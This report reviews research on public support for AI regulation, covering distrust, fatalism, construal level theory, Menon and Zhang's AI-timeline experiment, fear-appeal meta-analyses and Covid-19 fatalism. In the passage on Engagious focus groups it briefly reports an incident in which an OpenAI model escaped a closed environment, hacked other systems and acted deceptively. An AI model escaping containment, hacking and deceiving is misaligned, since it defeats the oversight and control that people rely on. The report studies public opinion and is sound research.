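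Distrust may change who people want to regulate AI more than whether they want it regulated. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of American voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported "independent" safety standards, perhaps partly because people can support rules described that way without trusting politicians or AI companies. About three-quarters of adults in that poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

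Distrust and demand for rules have gone together for some years. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in federal regulation, a share that has barely changed since 2023, and six in ten thought AI use was spreading too fast. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports the same combination in Britain. In 2023, 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, while 60% of respondents in another survey thought it was doing too little. If the two samples are comparable, at least 28% of the public held both views.

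### People who feel that nobody can control it

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, was afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he told the Associated Press in an interview that Fortune published. This is low self-efficacy, and most people could truthfully say the same about AI. It needn't reduce their support for regulation, which requires nothing of them beyond perhaps a vote. Believing that nobody could control AI would reduce support much more.

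A German survey comes close to measuring that belief. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews from June 2023 with 1,506 people aged 14 and over. About 40% strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. The researchers related this fear to opinions about regulation using a Bayesian network, a model of which answers help to predict which others. They estimated that 48% of people who strongly agreed thought the European Union's planned AI rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of people who strongly disagreed.

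People who are afraid that AI will escape control therefore seem to want tougher rules rather than give up on them. This evidence is limited, because about 77% of the respondents had never heard of the EU regulation, so many were probably forming their opinion of its strictness during the call. Fearing a loss of control is also different from believing that control is impossible. A fatalist would probably agree with the statement about uncontrollable AI, but so would many people who want strict laws because they think the laws could keep AI under control.

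Cremaschi and colleagues also found lower support among Germans who may simply care less about AI or politics. Nine in ten Germans wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 92% among those who had recently seen or heard something about AI in the media, 82% among those who hadn't, and 84% in a group that included non-voters. Nothing in the data suggests that people in the less supportive groups had looked into AI and then lost hope.

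Beliefs about inevitability are harder to establish. Bevan writes that Americans see the expansion of AI as "all but inevitable", but that is an analyst's reading of public opinion. Expecting AI to spread is also different from expecting it to cause a disaster whatever anyone does. People can expect AI to spread and still support regulating it, just as many people who expect cars to stay popular support speed limits.

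Around half of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey expected advanced AI to be developed "quickly with minimal safeguards", while 73% wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. At least about 23% must therefore have wanted strong regulation but expected not to get it (50 + 73 − 100). That is nearly half of those who expected weak safeguards, and the real share is probably higher because this is the smallest possible overlap. These people are pessimistic about what companies and governments will do, but they still want regulation.

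Another reason to feel powerless is the belief that China will build the same systems even if the United States holds back. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, against eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. Both results show that most Americans don't make competition with China the top priority. But a voter might favour caution and still think it would make no difference to what China builds, and the Fox question can't identify such people.

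*Governing Artificial Intelligence* provides weak evidence on this question. People who think national rules are futile because a rival will ignore them have a reason to prefer international ones. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain did prefer international regulation, but Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Perhaps few Americans think rivals make national rules futile, or perhaps they think international rules would be no better. In one survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 58% of British adults doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety.

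To test how the belief that "China will build it anyway" relates to support for limits on AI, a pollster would need to ask people whether American limits would reduce the danger if China set none, then compare support for limits between those who said yes and those who said no. The same approach would work for beliefs about inevitability. It would also help to offer "it is too late to do anything" as an answer, so that fatalists don't have to choose between regulation and no regulation.

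### What interviewing people once cannot show

All of these findings come from cross-sectional data, meaning researchers interviewed each person only once. They can compare people who feel powerless with people who don't, but they can't see whether anyone loses hope over time. Someone who wanted strict AI laws in 2023, saw none pass and gave up in 2025 would appear in a 2026 survey as a person with little interest in regulation, and their answers wouldn't show that they had once supported it.

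The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* may have missed the people who have given up most completely. It opened with a message explaining that it was about regulating AI and asking for consent, so someone who could no longer bear to think about the subject could have closed the window. Weighting the sample by age, gender and education doesn't correct for this, because the missing people differ from the respondents in their attitude to AI.

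As with efficacy and concern about climate change, it is unclear which came first. People who already wanted a ban on advanced AI may have become more inclined to think the government could enforce one. Bullock and colleagues say their data can't establish causation, and call for experiments, repeated surveys and measures of what people do as well as what they think.

Differences between groups can reverse from one poll to the next. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. In the Fox News poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think the use of AI was happening too fast. The AI Policy Institute also found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. A difference between hopeful and hopeless people in one survey therefore needs confirmation from another.

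The most direct way to test whether uncertainty about timelines affects support for regulation would be to compare people who expect dangerous AI at a particular time with people who say they have no idea when to expect it. The Future of Life Institute collected some of the data this would need. Of its respondents, 49% expected AI that matches human experts within two years, and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. But its release gives the two answers separately, so it isn't clear whether the people who wanted a pause were the ones who expected such AI soon.

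## Does making a danger feel closer raise support for policy?

Researchers can give people a date for powerful AI, rather than asking when they expect it, and then ask which policies they support. Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran such a survey experiment in March 2024, about AI taking people's jobs. They drew on construal level theory, which many climate campaigners have treated as a reason to make dangers feel close.

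### What construal level theory predicts

According to the theory, the further off an event seems, the more people think about its purpose and general character, and the less they think about practical details. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

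Time is one of four kinds of psychological distance, along with physical distance, social distance and how unlikely an event seems. Powerful AI could feel distant in all four ways to a nurse in rural Sweden who thinks that it might arrive in 2060 but quite possibly never will, and that it would mainly change life for programmers in California.

Campaigners reason that people put off dealing with an abstract danger, so making it concrete should get them to act. According to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the Australian Psychological Society recommends drawing attention to local effects of climate change, such as extra days of extreme heat in someone's town.

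The theory itself does not predict that making a danger feel closer will raise support for policy. If nearness brings practical details to mind, it should bring to mind the costs of a policy as well as the danger. Someone who likes the idea of "protecting workers from automation" in the abstract may think about the tax that pays for it once they picture it concretely. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* argues that closeness should change how people decide but not, by itself, how willing they are to act. In its two experiments, people who focused on climate change as something distant relied more on their scepticism when judging the risk and deciding what to support, while people who focused on it as something near relied more on their fear. If so, making a danger feel closer might raise support mainly among people who already fear it.

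### Does distance change how people think?

The evidence for the theory looks weaker than it did ten years ago. Soderberg, Callahan and Kochersberger (2015), in *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction*, pooled the published experiments and found that distance had medium-sized effects on how abstractly people think and on their judgements and behaviour. But researchers publish successful experiments more often than failed ones, so an average of published results can be too high. Calderon and colleagues describe a later reanalysis of the same data that corrected for this and put the effect on abstract thinking near zero.

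Calderon and colleagues then tested the theory with 11,775 people at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. To test distance in time, they repeated a 1998 experiment that had only 32 participants. People imagined doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, "securing the house". According to the theory, people thinking about next year should have chosen more of the abstract descriptions.

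People thinking about next year chose slightly more abstract descriptions than people thinking about tomorrow, with averages of 9.41 and 9.09. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. The instructions did work, because participants who rated the two dates said that next year felt much further away than tomorrow. But feeling that something was further away made very little difference to how abstractly people thought about it.

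Distance in space or likelihood had no detectable effect. Imagining someone unlike oneself had the opposite of the predicted effect, but this disappeared after Calderon and colleagues controlled for the abstract descriptions sounding more positive than the concrete ones.

Other large tests support the same conclusion. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, found an effect in the predicted direction but much smaller than earlier experiments had reported. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with two and a half times as many participants as the originals, 6,513 in all, and 19 failed to replicate.

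Nearness might still affect support for policies in some other way. Calderon and colleagues used a single measure of abstract thinking, and their participants were mostly young women, with an average age under 22. They also didn't test what people do or support as a result. But we can no longer safely assume that an early date for AI will rouse people just because a well-established theory predicts it.

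### Menon and Zhang's experiment

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many occupations, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group's text said this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another's said 2030 and the third's said 2060. The fourth group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

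Menon and Zhang found that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, according to the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces. Nor did shorter timelines increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for job retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth group, but their policy preferences were no different. So reading about AI and jobs seems to have worried people a little, whichever date they read.

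UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports that shorter timelines made people a bit more anxious. That conflicts with the abstract, which is more reliable, and with a later passage of the release, which reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss.

The 2060 result is the opposite of what campaigners would expect. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable. The result could also be due to chance, since they compared several texts on several questions. A text can also differ significantly from no text without differing significantly from the other two texts. The safer conclusion is that an early date had no clear advantage over a late one.

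Menon and Zhang could easily have missed a rise in support of two or three percentage points, but probably not one of ten. If their groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a policy that half the public supports, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size is between five and six points.

Their experiment is only indirect evidence about AI safety, because they asked about policies for workers. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) distinguish policies that compensate people for technological change from policies that try to prevent it. A basic income and retraining are compensation, while limiting automation is prevention. Limiting automation is therefore the closest to a safety rule, but its purpose in the experiment was to save jobs. Someone who isn't worried about losing their job in 2030 might still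 worry about an AI system that nobody can shut down.

Menon and Zhang also did not test uncertainty. Each text gave one date, so nobody read that experts disagree by decades. The fourth group heard nothing about timing, which is different from hearing that nobody knows. Testing how uncertainty affects support would require another group, whose text gave the whole range from 2026 to 2060.

The experiment is also old for this subject. In March 2024, people had to take the 2026 date on trust, and AI systems had not yet caused the incidents that made news in 2026.

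### Earlier warnings about automation

In 2019, before ChatGPT, Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, found something similar in three experiments on whether learning about automation would change people's politics. Many economists think machines threaten more American jobs than immigration or trade does, so workers who learned this might have blamed foreigners less and wanted more help with retraining. The information changed how serious a threat people thought automation was, but according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) it changed neither their views on immigration and trade nor their support for retraining. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes her conclusion that awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers.

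Yet warnings about technology sometimes change what people want from government. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh surveyed a representative sample of American workers and concluded that workers' perceived risk of losing their own jobs to robots or AI has a causal effect on their policy preferences and their plans at work. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the core task they perform most often. The videos affected their support for restrictions on technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

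Battiston and colleagues also ran their own experiment in late 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read an invented political statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, followed by a promise to protect workers. They were 6.7 percentage points more likely than people who read nothing to want politicians to intervene. But support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education rose only slightly, and by similar amounts whether people read a pessimistic, optimistic or mixed statement.

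Anelli and colleagues showed workers a machine doing their job, and Battiston and colleagues described the harm and offered a political response. A teacher who reads only a date, such as "2030", learns when something might happen but not what it would do to her school. The consequences may matter more to her than the year, which would help explain why Menon and Zhang's three texts had such similar effects.

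### What climate research has found

Researchers have studied the effect of nearness longest for climate change. In a British national survey that Alexa Spence and colleagues reported in 2012, people who felt climate change was closer were generally more concerned about it. This correlation doesn't show that closeness causes concern, because people who worry about climate change probably also notice more of it around them. People in the survey who expected serious effects on developing countries were also more prepared to act, so distance did not always go with inaction.

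van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the research that followed and found little evidence that distance is a major barrier to action. One reason is that most people don't find climate change distant. The review covered 27 opinion polls from places including China, the United States, Britain and Australia, and most people saw climate change as happening now and nearby. Almost half of American respondents already thought in 1997 that it had begun. A campaign to convince people that climate change is close is therefore mostly telling them what they think already.

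The review also covered 30 studies of attempts to change how distant climate change feels, and found very little evidence that such attempts increase climate action. For example, people who watched videos about its effects near their home had much the same intentions to protect the environment as people who watched videos about its effects far away. Such attempts don't always make climate change feel closer. In *Whose house is on fire*, Seger, Burkardt and colleagues tried to make it feel closer socially and in time, with inconsistent results.

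Ben Newell, the psychologist who wrote UNSW's article about the review, thinks campaigns would do better to strengthen people's belief that they can act and that their actions will work. He also warns that constantly describing the public as indifferent to a far-off problem could discourage people, who may wonder why they should bother if nobody else does.

Americans may have been in a similar position on AI when Menon and Zhang questioned them, since the median respondent to the AIMS survey already expected AGI, however they understood the term, within two years. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) adds that expected dates had been getting earlier. A predicted date of 2026 doesn't make AI feel any closer to someone who was expecting it in 2025. An early date would probably have surprised people more in Sweden, where most thought AI would never do every job.

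### When closeness does change minds

The best recent evidence that making a danger feel closer can affect policy support comes from *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy problem affects them personally. Whenever the writer pauses, a language model suggests a few words they can accept or ignore. In an experiment on science funding, people spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment because of cuts to medical training grants. In another, on satellite security, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives.

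Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these writers with two other groups. One read an expert's story on the same issue, such as a scenario from a NATO workshop. The other used the same system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
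|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, but they had a much larger effect on policy support for satellite security. An effect of 0.54 means that the average writer was more supportive than about 70% of the people who read the expert's story.

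Reading one of the expert's stories made the issue feel about half a standard deviation closer than unrelated writing did (0.44 for science funding and 0.52 for satellites, subtracting the first row from the second). But policy support barely differed between the two groups (−0.06 and 0.13 by the same subtraction). People can evidently come to feel that a problem is close to their own lives without wanting the government to do more about it.

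Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people who felt closer to the issue supported action more, and they estimated that writing a story affected support partly by making the issue feel closer. But they didn't assign closeness at random, so something else about writing the story, such as learning how much of daily life depends on satellites, could have changed both closeness and support. They also measured policy support with two questions on science funding in one experiment and a more sensitive set of seven questions on satellites in the other, which may explain some of the gap between the two issues.

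Familiarity probably explains some of it too. In the science funding experiment, among people who knew little about the issue, writing a story raised policy support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading one, but the effect was near zero among people who knew more. On satellites, both groups shifted.

AI safety could resemble either issue. Most people have heard plenty about AI and have feelings about it, as they do about science. Far fewer have a view on whether AI companies should have to report accidents, so a vivid story might change opinions on that more easily than on regulation in general.

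### Why an early date might not work

People may not believe an early date for AI. Construal level theory counts likelihood, like time, as a kind of distance. An early date that sounds far-fetched could therefore make AI seem closer in time but less likely, and the two effects could cancel out. A text that gives a date of 2060 might then make AI feel more real than one that gives 2026. The public is willing to doubt early dates. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public's median date for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than the experts'. An early date may also soon turn out to be a false alarm, a risk that a forecast for 2060 won't face for decades.

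Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that people need a reason to believe in a danger more than they need to know when it will come. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which liberals and conservatives turned dials to rate messages about AI as they heard them. The July message cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

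In August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped a closed environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They stopped treating future risks as scaremongering. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because Engagious is a message-testing firm, its groups were small, and it didn't assign people to the two messages at random. Still, it suggests that Menon and Zhang's 2026 text might have had more effect if people had read it after a similar incident.

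Support may not depend much on being convinced of the danger, though. In July, participants supported all six policies Engagious tested, including a shutdown switch and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Large majorities already want AI rules, which would limit how much any warning could raise support. A warning could still make the issue a higher priority for these people, but Menon and Zhang's policy questions didn't measure that.

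Firm views are another obstacle. Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as stubborn, and in their experiment an early date did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effect on jobs. It reduced their concerns overall, but its effect on the policies they wanted depended on their prior beliefs. Some groups moved in opposite directions, so the shifts could partly cancel out in an average.

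An early date might also persuade people that it is too late for policy to help, but this probably doesn't explain Menon and Zhang's results. In March 2024, AI arriving in 2026 would have left less than three years to pass a law, fund a programme and retrain a legal clerk, so someone who believed that date could reasonably have become more worried without becoming keener on retraining. Across the three texts combined, concern rose and support did not. However, only the 2060 text clearly raised worry about job loss, and it left 36 years to act. Readers of the 2026 text were not noticeably more worried, so most of them probably hadn't accepted the early date.

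That may change as early dates become easier to believe. Some of the liberals in Engagious' August groups took the danger seriously and liked the proposed rules, but worried that companies would ignore them or that the government would enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. If Menon and Zhang repeated their experiment now, they would learn more by also asking people whether they believed the date and thought each policy could work in time.

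## Did pandemics lead people to prepare or to give up?

Some of the liberals in the August focus groups believed that AI was dangerous but doubted that anyone would enforce the rules. According to the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages, people who hold both beliefs are the most likely to ignore a danger. Covid-19 let researchers test this on a large scale, because governments asked whole populations to take precautions against a virus that nobody could be sure of escaping.

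### Controlling the danger or the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the model in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, partly to explain why frightening messages fail. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), she applied it to environmental and technological hazards as well as diseases.

In the model, someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to harm them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US officials said that about 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people used them, because they thought their own homes had less radon than average.

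If the threat seems serious, the person then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If the message doesn't address this, they rely on past experience and existing beliefs. People who think they can avert the harm try to control the danger, like a sunbather who starts wearing sunscreen. People who think they can't avert it try to control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, deny the risk or get angry with whoever is warning them.

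| | Efficacy seems high | Efficacy seems low |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat seems high** | Action against the danger | Avoidance, denial or anger |
| **Threat seems low** | No response | No response |

Witte also described a critical point, at which perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People with moderate efficacy do more as the threat grows, until they reach that point and abruptly give up. This could matter for AI timelines. Suppose a voter thinks a good law would take five years to pass and work. If her expected date for dangerous AI moved from 2045 to 2035, she might support the law more strongly, but if it moved to 2028, she might stop thinking about the issue.

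Witte suggested that people feel least able to deal with hazards that are new, poorly understood and slow to show their harm. She thought radioactive waste and DNA technology, among others, combined high threat with low efficacy, and advanced AI seems to belong with them. However, she counted angry protests by people living next to a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, along with denial, but a campaigner for AI safety would count a protest as mobilisation. So even if her model is right about who won't accept a warning's advice, some of those people may still be politically active.

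### Do warnings without a remedy backfire?

The strongest version of the theory predicts that a frightening message will do more harm than good if it doesn't mention efficacy. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this by pooling 248 samples with about 27,000 people. On average, people who saw a frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to what it recommended, in their attitudes, intentions or behaviour, than people who saw a milder message or none. The effect was 0.43 when the message also said that the remedy works or that people can carry it out, and 0.21 when it said neither.

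Efficacy therefore matters, as the model predicts, since including it roughly doubled the effect. But messages without it still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear backfired. They also tested whether too much fear puts people off. Across 21 samples, highly frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

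This evidence that frightening messages don't make people give up is weaker than it looks. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus that doesn't mention the vaccine probably knows there is one, but someone who reads about AI that nobody can shut down may not know of any remedy. Results also varied a great deal between experiments. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella, one of those that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, the threat had no effect among about 280 people who read a low-efficacy message, but a large effect (0.81) among a similar number who read a high-efficacy message.

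*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people to separate the effect of telling people that an action works from the effect of telling them that they can do it. It counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they were capable of the action made almost no difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without). Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy, such as by saying that people can catch HIV while using a condom, had a positive effect of 0.23, though only 17 comparisons tested this.

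If that result carries over to politics, campaigners for AI rules should spend more effort on showing that the rules would work than on telling people that writing to a senator is easy. That is far from certain, because four-fifths of the comparisons concerned health, where people usually benefit from their own actions. Across the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, frightening messages had an average effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Only one of the studies that Bigsby and Albarracín found varied the two kinds of efficacy independently, so the evidence for a difference between the two kinds comes mostly from comparing different studies.

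People's intentions are also easier to change than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

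### The fatalism effect

*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, run in the last week of March 2020, just after Britain went into lockdown. On average, participants guessed that one contagious person would infect 28 others, while expert estimates at the time ranged from one to six.

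Akesson and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read that, according to studies, an infected person passes the virus to two others. Another read that the number is five, and the third read nothing. Both messages were accurate because studies gave different estimates. As in Menon and Zhang's experiment on AI dates, the groups that read a message saw only one expert figure, and nobody read that the experts disagreed.

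The messages only partly corrected people's beliefs. Afterwards, the average guess was about 21 among people who read "two", 26 among those who read "five" and 29 among those who read no message. Participants then said how likely they were to take three precautions over the next seven days, and how likely they would be to do so if the outbreak was still going on in two months. The table compares the two groups that read a figure, adjusting for differences such as age and education.

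| Precaution | Share willing, told "two" | Difference among those told "five" |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid people at high risk, next 7 days | 93.2% | −2.3 points |
| Avoid people at high risk, in 2 months | 93.7% | −2.6 points |
| Wash hands frequently, next 7 days | 98.1% | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| Wash hands frequently, in 2 months | 98.4% | −1.3 points |
| Work from home, next 7 days | 46.5% | −2.8 points (not significant) |
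| Work from home, in 2 months | 46.6% | −1.9 points (not significant) |

People who read the more alarming figure were less willing to take each precaution, but only three of the six differences were statistically significant. Akesson and colleagues call this the fatalism effect. They also found that a higher estimate of infectiousness made people less optimistic about their future. The results held when they left out people who had rushed through the survey or guessed the maximum of 100 infections.

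The effect is worth taking seriously, but it is small. Akesson and colleagues estimate that willingness to avoid high-risk people falls by about half a percentage point for each extra person someone believes a carrier will infect. They think correcting the public's overestimate of infectiousness, which was more than 20 people, could bring substantial gains. At half a point per person, the gain would be more than ten points. But 93% of the group that read "two" were already willing, which leaves at most seven points to gain, so the half-point estimate can't hold across the whole range. The study also measured stated intentions, from a sample that didn't represent either country, in the first weeks of a frightening event.

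### When giving up makes sense

Akesson and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which people give up for sensible reasons. Let *p* be the chance that someone catches the virus even if they avoid their friends, for example while buying food. Let *q* be the separate chance that their friends would infect them. Someone who sees their friends has a total risk of *p + q − pq*, so seeing them adds *q*(1 − *p*). People will stay at home if that added risk matters more to them than the pleasure of seeing their friends.

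Believing that the virus is more infectious raises both *p* and *q*. A higher *q* makes friends more dangerous, which is a reason to stay at home. A higher *p* makes staying at home less useful, because the person will probably catch the virus in the shop. The effect of *p* wins, and people become more likely to socialise, when

*p* + γ*q* > 1

where γ is how fast *p* rises compared with *q* as the virus seems more infectious. If they rise equally fast, γ is 1, and the inequality can hold only when a person who socialises has at least a 75% chance of infection. (The lowest case is *p* = *q* = 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25.) If the unavoidable risk rises four times as fast as the avoidable one, a total risk of just over 25% can be enough.

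Suppose someone will meet 20 contagious people over a month, ten in unavoidable meetings, such as those at work, and ten while seeing friends. These numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Akesson and colleagues. If each meeting carries a risk *r*, cancelling the ten with friends lowers the chance of infection by (1 − *r*)¹⁰ − (1 − *r*)²⁰.

| Risk per meeting | Chance of infection, all 20 meetings | Chance of infection, 10 meetings | Reduction in points |
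|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 64% | 40% | 24 |
| 20% | 99% | 89% | 10 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Each figure is rounded separately. The benefit peaks at 25 percentage points, when the risk per meeting is about 6.7% and the total risk is 75%. Someone who raises their estimate of the risk per meeting from 1% to 5% has more reason to cancel, but someone who raises it from 5% to 20% has less, and at 50% cancelling achieves almost nothing.

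In the same example, someone who thinks all four risks in the table are equally likely gains about 11 points on average by cancelling. Someone who is sure the risk is 50% gains only 0.1 points, so uncertainty gives a pessimist a reason to act. But someone who is sure the risk is 5% gains 24 points, more than twice as much as the uncertain person.

The same reasoning applies to a voter who fears that AI laws will come too late. On this model, people become fatalistic when they are confident that the harm is nearly unavoidable, so uncertainty about AI timelines should make them less fatalistic. But the model assumes that people weigh how much difference an action makes, so it doesn't apply to someone who has stopped listening out of fear.

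Akesson and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people who thought the virus was very infectious may have expected everyone else to catch it anyway and seen no social value in slowing it down. The study's main questions covered infectiousness, hospital treatment and death, and the answers don't show whether participants thought their own risk was anywhere near 75%.

### Other evidence of fatalism

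Jason Kerwin found signs of the same reasoning in his study of sexual behaviour and beliefs about HIV risk among men in Malawi. University of Michigan's *Fatalism and its Effect on Behavior* quotes the conclusion that overstating a risk too much can make people "give up and stop trying to protect themselves", but adds that this is the opposite of the usual pattern. Akesson and colleagues report that Kerwin found fatalism only in some groups, whereas they found it on average.

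Messages can also make people more fatalistic directly. Hayes and Clerk argue in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* that the virus encouraged fatalism because it was invisible, spread easily and often infected people without their knowing where they had caught it. In their experiment with Americans, described in *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal*, one message argued that the pandemic was unstoppable and that fighting it might do more harm than good, as some people argue about climate change. That message made people more fatalistic, while a hopeful one about people's ability to cope together made them less so.

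In *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, Hayes and Clerk also found that more fatalistic people were less inclined to support measures against the virus. This is a correlation, so people who already disliked them may have found it convenient to believe the measures were useless.

### Fear and efficacy during Covid-19

Most research on the pandemic found that frightened people took more precautions. In *Compliance Without Fear*, Jørgensen, Bor and Petersen surveyed 26,508 people in eight Western democracies between 19 March and 16 May 2020. In every country, people who felt more threatened by the virus did more to protect themselves and others. People who felt able to follow the advice also did more, and fear made little difference to how much they did.

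*COVID-19 risk perception and public compliance with preventive measures* found the same link between worry and compliance, using several rounds of household surveys in the Middle East and North Africa. Compliance rose and then fell, and it dropped markedly among people who had already caught the virus.

*Protective behavior during the second wave of the COVID-19 pandemic in Denmark* reports that people complied more with precautions if they felt personally threatened, thought the precautions made a difference, found them easy to follow and trusted institutions. Feeling threatened was less strongly linked to behaviour among people with the other three beliefs.

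That doesn't fit Witte's model well. If a sense of efficacy turns fear into action, then fear should have the most effect on people who believe the precautions work. In Denmark it seems to have had the least effect on them, perhaps because they were going to comply anyway. Fear and efficacy look more like two separate reasons to act, either of which may be enough. For AI, this would mean a voter who thinks a safety law is cheap and effective may support it without being very worried, as participants in Engagious' July groups did.

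These surveys don't contradict the fatalism effect. They measure how threatened people feel, while Akesson and colleagues changed beliefs about how easily the virus spreads. Believing that a virus spreads easily can make people feel both more threatened and less able to escape it. The surveys are also mostly correlational, and taking precautions may itself make people more aware of the threat. Yet fatalism can't have been the main response to Covid-19. According to *Beyond what meets the eye*, studies of the first wave found that only 5–12% of people didn't follow government guidelines.

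### Pandemic fatigue

Compliance with some precautions did fall later, and the World Health Organization blamed pandemic fatigue. Some researchers doubted that it existed, because people might also stop complying if they thought the virus had become less dangerous or if they lost trust in the government. Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, tried to settle this by measuring the feeling directly. They define pandemic fatigue as growing weariness with the recommended precautions and declining motivation to follow them or keep informed.

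On this definition, someone who stayed two metres from others for months and is now too worn out to continue is fatigued. In this report's terms, that person has disengaged, though they may still think the precaution works. Someone who doesn't keep their distance because they never thought it would help has low response efficacy, not fatigue.

Lilleholt and colleagues measured information fatigue with three statements, such as "I am sick of hearing about COVID-19", and behavioural fatigue with three more, including one about feeling strained by the rules. In surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, fatigue rose between October 2020 and March 2021. It had fallen in both countries by September 2021, after levelling off for a time in Germany. People evidently recover from fatigue, at least when the demands on them ease.

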